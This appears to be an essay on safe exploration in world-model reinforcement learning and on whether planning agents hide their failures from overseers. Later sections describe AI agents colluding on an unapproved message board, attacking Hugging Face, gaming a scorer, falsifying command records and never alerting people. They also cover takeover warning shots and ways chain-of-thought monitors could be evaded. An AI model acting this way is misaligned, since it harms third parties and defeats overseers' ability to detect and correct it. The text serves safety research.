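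The limit still allows some harm, because it applies to an average. Suppose scraping a wall counts as 1 unit of harm, knocking a person over counts as 100, and the limit is an average of 0.1 units per trip. A robot can meet this limit exactly by scraping a wall on one trip in ten, or by never touching a wall but knocking someone over once in 1,000 trips. At 200 trips a day, the second robot would knock someone over about every five days. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey *Towards Safe World Models* (October 2026) that a planner can meet an average limit while permitting a few severe violations. Designers can instead cap the probability of a particular event or forbid it in every run.

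Many formulations also discount later costs. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a collision 300 steps into a run counts for only 0.05.

A limit of zero would close these gaps, since costs are never negative. But *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports that as the limit approaches zero, existing methods often exceed it or fail to complete their tasks.

### How SafeDreamer weighs reward against cost

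SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, which trains an agent in short imagined runs. SafeDreamer's world model predicts a safety penalty as well as a reward for each imagined state. A second critic estimates the total penalty still to come.

Huang and colleagues built three versions. The first plans before every action:

1. It draws many action sequences, some at random and some from an actor that has learned only to earn reward.
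2. The world model predicts the reward and cost of each sequence. The program scales the cost up to a whole episode. For example, if a sequence of 15 steps has a predicted cost of 0.06 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the estimate is 0.06 / 15 × 1,000 = 4.
3. Sequences below the cost limit count as safe. If there are enough of them, the program ranks them by reward. If not, it ranks all the sequences by cost, lowest first.
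4. It draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. After a fixed number of rounds, it carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final distribution.

The second version adds a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which sets the penalty per unit of cost. The program ranks the safe sequences by reward minus λ times cost. λ rises when the real cost of recent episodes is above the limit and can fall when it is below. In this invented example, the limit is 2 and λ is 2.

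| Route | Predicted reward | Predicted cost | Score in the first version | Score in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the crates | 9 | 4 | rejected | rejected |
| Close to the wall | 7 | 1 | 7 | 7 − 2 × 1 = 5 |
| Down the middle | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The first version drives close to the wall, while the second drives down the middle. The third version doesn't plan when it acts. Its actor trains in imagined runs of 15 steps, with a similar penalty to discourage unsafe actions.

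Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer in Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots must reach a place or push an object without hitting obstacles. On five tasks using only camera images, the third version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier agent with a world model, and its score for safety violations was 94.3% lower. In a task with moving obstacles, the first version earned more reward than the third, perhaps because it could predict the movements as it acted. In a box-pushing task, the third version learned to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box and push it quickly. The planning versions had difficulty finding this trick, possibly because they compared too few sequences and didn't look far enough ahead.

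### Safe when finished, but not while learning

Huang and colleagues describe SafeDreamer's final cost as nearly zero, measured over ten episodes of 1,000 steps with learning switched off. This is a small sample for detecting rare accidents, since a robot that collides in one episode out of 20 has a 60% chance of completing ten without a collision.

Huang and colleagues measured harm during training separately, as the average cost per step. SafeDreamer trained for two million steps on the camera tasks, so even an average of 0.001 would mean a total cost of 2,000. They write that their agents behaved safely from the beginning of training. But the cost predictor learns from the agent's experience, so it can hardly learn to recognize collisions unless some occur. In the second version, the multiplier also rises only after real episodes have incurred too much cost.

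A newer method, ITES, depends even more clearly on real mistakes. Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026), in *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, designed it for long tasks, on which they found that methods such as SafeDreamer deteriorate. One policy sets nearby subgoals, and a second policy learns to reach them while a world model and a cost model check its imagined movements for danger. To train these models, the agent first takes 30,000 random steps in the environment. The cost model then learns from a store of experience balanced between safe and unsafe states, so the agent needs experience of unsafe states. Random steps are harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot they would risk the accidents that safe exploration is supposed to prevent.

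### Asking people about imagined behaviour

People already know about many dangers, so an agent could ask them instead of finding out for itself. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for this called ReQueST. A network first learns how the world responds to actions. ReQueST uses this world model to invent behaviour, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several other networks learn to predict these labels and together form a reward model. The agent then plans its actions using both models.

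The program generates four kinds of hypothetical behaviour: some for which the reward networks' predictions differ, some with high predicted reward, some with low predicted reward, and some unlike anything the user has labelled. The behaviour with high predicted reward guards against model exploitation by showing the user what the agent would do if it followed the current reward model. The user can then correct errors in the model before the agent acts on them.

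In one test, agents learned in one corner of a square and then had to start from the opposite corner, close to a trap. An agent whose user had labelled only behaviour from the training environment failed 75% of the time, while the ReQueST agent never entered the trap. However, the users were programs that knew the correct labels. In this task the program could also place the imagined agent anywhere, without working out how it would get there. The world model learned from random movement, which can itself lead into danger. Reddy and colleagues suggested reusing one such model for many tasks, or training it on recordings of careful experts.

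In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people and recordings of careful play. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring a simulated arena with a cliff around it, trying not to fall off. A network learned to predict what they would see after each action. Contractors then spent ten hours watching clips generated by the network and drawing curves showing how well the agent was doing at each moment. The agent's task was to eat three apples. It imagined 128 random action sequences, carried out the first half of the best one, then planned again.

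A model-free agent learned to eat all three apples, but it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent ate two on average. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them happened when the contractors made mistakes while recording their play.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the training. The resulting agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had supplied the knowledge of the danger by marking positions near the edge as bad, so the world model only had to predict when the agent was getting close.

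In another arena, the distance between two blocks determined an ordinary agent's reward. The model-free agent pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high whether or not it ate any apples. Only ReQueST could do the task, because its reward came from people's judgements of the imagined clips.

This approach requires that people can recognise the dangers and, to some extent, that warning signs come before the harm. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor, where a safe grip can turn into a broken cup with almost no warning. They also warn that future systems may interfere with their own rewards in ways that people can't recognise. SafeDreamer and the 2026 methods covered in this section instead receive a cost signal and don't need people to label imagined behaviour. Two of the 2026 methods focus on keeping the agent safe throughout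 learning.

### Planners look for gaps in the model

Suppose the agent has learned about danger from people or from past accidents, and its cost predictions are usually right. Model exploitation can still turn rare errors into frequent accidents. Say a planner compares 100 dangerous shortcuts with a few slow, safe routes, and the model wrongly rates each shortcut as safe with a probability of 2%. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one shortcut passes the check is

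1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 87%.

The robot then takes a dangerous shortcut on most trips, although the model is right about 98% of them.

Designers can make the agent pessimistic, so that it treats an uncertain prediction as a prediction of a bad outcome. This helps only if the agent can tell which of its predictions are uncertain. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same experience and measure how much their predictions differ. The differences are usually larger in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones.

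The networks in an ensemble can also all make the same wrong prediction, since they learned from the same records. Wang and colleagues add that uncertainty estimates can be right on average and still be wrong for the plans the agent selects.

### A cautious policy that can always take over

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, a method that combines pessimism with a starting policy that is safe but performs poorly. Developers can train the starting policy in a simulator or on recorded data. A new policy may act only while the starting policy could still take over and finish the run within the safety limit.

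To check this, SOOPER estimates what would happen if the agent took action *a* in state *s* and followed the cautious policy from then on:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = the expected sum of γᵗ [*c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) + κ‖σ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)‖] over all later steps *t*.

Here *c* is the cost of each step, σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state, and κ sets how heavily uncertainty counts. The new policy may take the action if

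discounted cost so far + γᵗ*Q*(*s*, *a*) < *d*,

where *t* is now the number of steps already taken. Otherwise the cautious policy acts instead. The agent makes this check before every action, so when an action fails the check, the previous one has already shown that the cautious policy can finish within the limit.

Suppose a delivery robot with a cost limit of 5 has already incurred a cost of 1 when it comes to a narrow gap between two shelves. With no discount and κ set to 10, the check might go as follows.

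| | Predicted cost | Total uncertainty | Penalty for uncertainty | Total, with cost so far | Which policy acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First day | 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 | cautious |
| After more driving nearby | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 4 | new |

The predicted penalty for the gap is the same on both occasions. On the first day, the robot stays out because it has too little information about the gap. Driving nearby improves its model until the gap passes the check.

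The new policy practises inside the world model, where it can try actions that the check would block. When it tries one, the imagined run ends, and the policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to stay in control when it can do better than the cautious policy. The training also adds a bonus for uncertainty, σ, which draws the agent towards places it doesn't know, although the same σ holds it back when it acts outside the world model.

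Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode, from the first to the last. Their proof rests on these assumptions:

- The cautious policy meets the limit in every version of the world that fits what the developers know at the start.
- The true behaviour of the world always lies within the error margin that the model reports.
- The world is smooth, so a small change in the situation or the action changes the result only slightly. The developers know how large these changes can be.
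- Random disturbances are independent from step to step and follow a normal distribution of constant width.

These assumptions are strong. Developers have to know enough about the dangers to build a safe policy before the agent starts to learn. The practical version uses an ensemble of neural networks, and the proof covers it only if the disagreement between the networks bounds their error. The limit applies to an average, so an agent can still have a collision without violating the guarantee. Wendl and colleagues leave stricter limits on particular states to future work.

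SOOPER stayed within its safety limit throughout learning on all five simulated tasks in which the dynamics differed from those the cautious policy had trained on. Wendl and colleagues also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, the car's reward rose to about twice that of the cautious policy, and the car stayed within the limit. These results are better evidence for safe learning than SafeDreamer's final scores because they cover all of training and include a physical machine.

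### Expanding a safe zone

In some applications, even one safety violation is unacceptable. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, require the agent to obey its safety rule at every step, under every policy it uses while learning. They argue that this is almost impossible for an agent that starts with no model, because it could only discover dangers by running into them.

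Their agent therefore starts with a rough model that gives a set of possible next states for each action instead of a single prediction. The true next state must always be in the set. The agent takes an action only if every state in the set is safe and offers at least one further action that meets this same condition. The state-action pairs that meet the condition form the feasible zone. Data from inside the zone make the sets smaller, which enlarges the zone by allowing more actions.

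This works only if observations inside the zone reveal something about the world outside it. Suppose a robot brakes one metre from the edge of a platform and slides 3 cm. If the length of the slide changes by at most 2 cm for each metre the robot moves, it will slide at most 4 cm when it brakes half a metre from the edge, so it can infer that braking there is safe without trying it. If there is a patch of ice near the edge, the assumption is false and the robot may fall.

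Yang and colleagues prove that the zone grows until it reaches an equilibrium, where the agent can't enlarge the zone without better data, which it could only get by leaving the zone. In tests on classic control tasks, the agent reached this point within a few rounds without breaking its rule. The equilibrium also limits what the agent can learn safely, so there may be safe places outside the zone that it can never check.

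### Hazards that nobody listed

All these methods need a definition of harm. Wang and colleagues distinguish two failures that may look the same after an accident. In one, the designers listed the hazard but the agent underestimated it. For example, a robot's model estimates a 5% chance of falling on a wet ramp when the real chance is 50%. More data can correct the estimate, and pessimism can prevent the fall if the model's uncertainty is high enough.

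In the other failure, nobody listed the hazard. Suppose the robot parks its cart in front of a fire exit. Its model predicts exactly where the cart will stand, but the designers penalized only falls and collisions. The predicted penalty and the uncertainty are both zero, so a pessimistic agent parks there as readily as any other. People who watch the imagined behaviour, as in ReQueST, might notice the blocked exit if the clip shows it and they know what the door is for.

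A world model may also leave out a hazard that doesn't affect the reward. Wang and colleagues stress that a feature can be irrelevant to the task and still matter for safety. Huang and colleagues found that SafeDreamer's ability to reduce safety violations depended strongly on training its world model to reconstruct the agent's observations, and on how much information the model's hidden states could hold.

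Safety measures can even corrupt the model. Suppose a robot's policy proposes driving through a gap, but a safety system brakes instead and nothing happens. If the log pairs the proposed action with the harmless result, a model trained on it learns that driving through the gap is safe. The log has to record the action the robot carried out, as SOOPER's does.

### Agents that work on a computer

A language-model agent that uses a browser or a command line could test its actions in the same way. Before the agent clicks a button, a language model would predict the next page and any lasting effects, and the agent would drop actions with bad predicted outcomes. Huang and colleagues suggest treating language models as world models in future safety research. Wang and colleagues count studies of language agents only as background evidence unless the studies test a learned world model.

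Some of the conditions for safe exploration are easier to meet on a computer. The agent usually has a cautious policy available, which is to do nothing and ask the user, whereas a self-driving car can't stop making decisions at speed. The agent can also often try a command on a copy of the files and see the actual result. A copy doesn't help with an email or a payment, because those take effect on somebody else's machine.

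The smoothness assumption fits computers badly. "Archive" and "Delete" may be neighbouring buttons, and one extra character in a command can change which files it removes. An agent therefore learns little about an action from trying a very similar one, so the guarantees for SOOPER and for the feasible zone don't apply. Attackers can also tamper with the text the agent reads. Wang and colleagues mention Evo-Attacker, a method that alters the results tools return to language-model agents and adapts its changes over time. If the agent bases its predictions on the altered results, an attacker can make a harmful action look safe.

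Language models have one advantage with hazards that nobody listed. An agent freeing up disk space may have no rule against deleting family photos, but a language model has been trained on enough text about people to predict that the owner would miss them. This prediction protects the photos only if the agent uses it to decide what to delete.

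## Does an agent that fails only in simulation give fewer warnings?

An agent that makes its mistakes only in imagination spares the world the damage, but it also leaves its overseers with less to see. This is a drawback if the mistakes are failed attempts at something the overseers would have wanted to stop. The argument has three premises:

1. Overseers find out that an agent is pursuing something unwanted mainly by seeing it try and fail.
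2. An agent that learns by trial and error has to make such attempts, because it has no other way to discover which ones work.
3. An agent that plans can reject failing attempts internally and act only on a plan that it expects to succeed.

If all three are true, the first attempt that overseers see may be one that works.

Suppose the managers of a building don't want the delivery robot to take a shortcut through a clinic, so they install a sensor that sounds an alarm when the robot enters. The robot earns points for fast deliveries and loses points for each alarm. The sensor misses one crossing in 50, when a cleaner has propped the door open. A robot that tries the shortcut at random will set off the alarm 49 times on average before it gets through undetected, and the managers will have intervened long before then. A robot with a good model of the sensor predicts the alarm and stays out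 until it sees the door propped open. The alarm has never sounded, so the managers think the robot respects the rule.

### One strategy, found in two ways

The essayist Gwern Branwen discusses a similar case in *AI Risk Demos*. An agent on a small grid earns a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera is supposed to end the run after the first block. The unwanted strategy is to get around the camera and push in more blocks. A DQN agent, a model-free learner that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, learned this strategy after perhaps 100,000 trials. It had to make the right moves by chance many times before it started to favour them.

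Branwen thinks such demonstrations can falsely reassure viewers that any AI would have to try an unwanted strategy so often that somebody would notice and switch it off. A program that runs a tree search over a model of the grid could find the same strategy without having acted on it.

The change could also be abrupt. In Branwen's example, which uses illustrative numbers, a program that runs 1,000 simulations per decision might usually find acceptable strategies, while one that runs 10,000 might usually find the unwanted one. A better world model could have the same effect as a longer search. If the model leaves out the supervisor's reactions, the program will find no advantage in interfering with him and will appear safe. Once the model includes those reactions, the program's behaviour can change without any real-world practice.

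The planner in this example gets a complete model of the grid from its programmers. A real agent would have to learn how its overseers react. If it learned this by provoking them, the overseers would still get warnings. But it could also learn from text. Language models train on a lot of writing about audits, monitoring and security, so they may need few experiments of their own.

Michaël Trazzi built another grid, in which an agent serves a supervisor while it is weak and turns on him once it is strong enough to win. The agent took about 2,000 rounds to learn this and turned on the supervisor many times along the way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the demonstration would be much more convincing if the agent did this the first time. One answer was to imagine that the first 1,999 rounds took place in the agent's mind, which is roughly how Dreamer practises. *Investigating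 the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues, 2025) used a more varied version of this grid and found that deep reinforcement learning agents turned on the supervisor only when they were deliberately trained to.

### Will failed attempts come before successful ones?

AI safety researchers have argued about this question on public forums for years. They call a visible failure of this kind a warning shot. Some doubt that the most serious attempts to take control will come with a warning shot. They distinguish an AI's ability to take control from its abilities to deceive people and to judge whether an attempt would succeed. They argue that if the last two develop first, the AI won't make an attempt until it is likely to win, even if all its abilities improve gradually.

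Their opponents pointed out that people often catch one another lying and cheating, and expected the same with AI. One of them, writing before today's reasoning models existed, estimated a 90% chance of an incident comparable to a crime such as embezzlement, 60% for one that causes major damage, and 20% for a failed attempt to take over the world. These estimates assume that progress is gradual and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems could do such things. Both sides accepted that a takeover could succeed without a failed attempt before it. They disagreed about how likely the lesser failures were, and apparently about whether such failures would make governments and companies much more careful.

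The best reason to expect early failures is that AI systems are flawed and their abilities are uneven. A system can be excellent at programming and poor at predicting people, so it may overrate its chances of success. It may also be unable to wait, because its developers could retrain or replace it. The first attempt will come from the most overconfident system rather than a typical one.

A simple simulation illustrates this last point. Each of 1,000 AI systems estimates how many years it needs to prepare for an attempt. The right answer is 10, and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest estimate is usually below 4, so the first attempt comes much too early. With 10 systems, the first attempt typically comes at about 7.5 years, and with three it has a fair chance of coming on time.

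The simulation assumes that the systems err independently. Thousands of copies of one model probably share misjudgements, so they may behave more like a single system. The accuracy of each system's predictions matters more. Model exploitation makes a planner fail visibly where its world model is wrong. As world models improve, overseers should see fewer of these failures.

### The Hugging Face incident

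In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that were each supposed to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 of these had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale to its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol. The rest ran on Sol itself.

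These agents could reason at length, yet they gave plenty of warnings. According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, agents had been using a message board since May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity brought down a shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on July 7, one day before agents set up the message board they used in the attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others.

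The first premise therefore overstates how well overseers recognise warnings. They had the warnings, but the incident responders didn't recognise what the message board meant. Other attempts didn't look like failures, because agents sometimes found forbidden shortcuts during training and the automatic scoring rewarded the results. OpenAI later found that this behaviour had become more common as training went on.

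Longer reasoning didn't make the agents more discreet either. OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board, although they also had more time to act. Many had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An agent that can't find a permitted plan may then consider plans that break the rules.

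The agents also wrongly predicted that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. They had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but most joined the attack partly to learn more about this scorer. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks. If they had known this, they would probably have cheated without attacking anyone. This case fits the argument, because a more accurate world model would have given overseers fewer warnings.

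When agents couldn't predict a result, they tested it for real. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from them. One such experiment permanently ended the agent's run, so the group lost more than a hypothesis, which is all that Popper's scientists lose. Other agents then posted warnings not to repeat the experiment.

Overseers can't count on other agents to alert them. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering alerting a person or reporting the activity, and none did so. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot and isn't sure there will be another as clear. The agents worked hard to fool the automatic scorer but rarely seemed concerned with hiding from people, though she thinks they could easily have done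 so.

### Counting the attempts that never happened

The incident doesn't reveal how many attempts the agents considered and dropped. If an agent's model correctly rejects a share *q* of the plans that would fail, the number of failures overseers see is

visible failures = failing plans considered × (1 − *q*).

| Failing plans considered | Share rejected internally | Visible failures |
|---|---|---|
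| 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 100 | 90% | 10 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 10 |

An agent that tests nothing and one that rejects 999 out of every 1,000 bad plans could both have ten visible failures, but the second is much closer to succeeding without warning.

The transcripts don't fill this gap, because OpenAI selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion or of contact with the message board. An agent that thought of contacting the others and decided against it would normally not be among them. The 700 attackers are therefore known cases from a much larger group, and nobody has counted the agents in that group that considered something similar.

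### Internal trials leave traces

The main reply to the argument is that overseers can inspect the internal trials. A developer can record every move that MuZero's search tries, with its value and number of visits, including moves in plans the search rejected. But people can't read MuZero's hidden states as positions, and at 800 simulations per move, 40 moves produce 32,000 entries for one game. Dreamer's model can turn its imagined states into pictures, so people could watch a robot fall in a simulated run, but only during training.

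Chains of thought are easier to read, and they can show why an agent dropped a plan. In one case Wijk and colleagues describe, an agent had prepared to tamper with the scoring. It put the chance that this would help at less than 5% and the risk to its own task at more than 10%, perhaps 20%. It then removed what it had set up, minutes before submitting its answer. In another case, an agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for data access. A second agent objected that this would manipulate a real person, and the first gave up the idea.

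An observer who saw only the agents' actions would find no tampering and no sent email. The chains of thought show that one agent dropped its plan because the odds were bad, while the other plan ended because of an ethical objection. The first is a warning, since the agent might go ahead if the odds improve. The second is mildly reassuring, although both agents were taking part in the wider misconduct.

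An agent that tests its plans internally could give earlier warnings than one that learns by trial and error, because overseers could read text like this before the agent acted. However, an agent has to represent a bad option to reject it, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every mention of a forbidden action would also flag agents that correctly rejected it.

OpenAI uses automated monitors to read chains of thought and is extending them to all work in which its models can use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

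Reading the text is also a lot of work. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, even though Sol agents had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. Agents had also falsified some records of their commands in at least 96 transcripts, apparently as small tests. The agents showed little tendency to manipulate their chains of thought, which is one reason the investigators learned so much from them.

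### Why the text may become less useful

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues argued for monitoring chains of thought. According to the technology site Gizmodo, they called such monitoring valuable but "fragile". It is valuable partly because an ordinary transformer does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a plan that takes many steps to work out should leave at least some traces in the text. However, a chain of thought can still omit what decided the answer.

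It is fragile because developers can make the text less informative, even by accident. If training rewards only the final result, a model has no direct incentive to hide its reasoning. But if developers also penalise it for writing about forbidden plans, it may learn to carry out those plans without writing about them. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it would use more reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour during training. This could reduce such behaviour, but any reward models that score the chain of thought could also teach the agent to conceal unsafe behaviour.

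Developers can also build networks that need less text to reason. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it produces a token, so it can do more steps of reasoning without text. The Sokoban network DRC similarly rejects blocked routes without producing text. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped transformers in GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The experts who told Fortune they were alarmed feared that other companies would take the method further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. They didn't necessarily think it had made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts the effects of AI, called for an industry-wide standard.

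Whatever the cause, Astra's chain of thought is less useful to monitors. OpenAI's system card, the safety document it published with the model, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card as explaining that the chain of thought contains less incriminating information about misbehaviour. OpenAI tested monitorability in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it encouraged the model to evade monitoring. The Stack, in *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports that Astra scored significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths.

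Astra also seems better able to control what it writes. The trade site Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on chain-of-thought controllability, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This presumably measures how well a model follows instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. A model that does this well could more easily keep a plan out of the text, though the score doesn't show that it would do so unprompted.

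In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that such models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. So far, the evidence comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, and Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning disguised as ordinary text and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, planning an attack as long as the one on Hugging Face would probably still leave readable traces. But the more steps a network can take without writing, the longer the plans it can test unseen. Overseers would then have to rely on probes and interventions like those that revealed the rejected routes of the Sokoban network, which is tiny compared with a language model.
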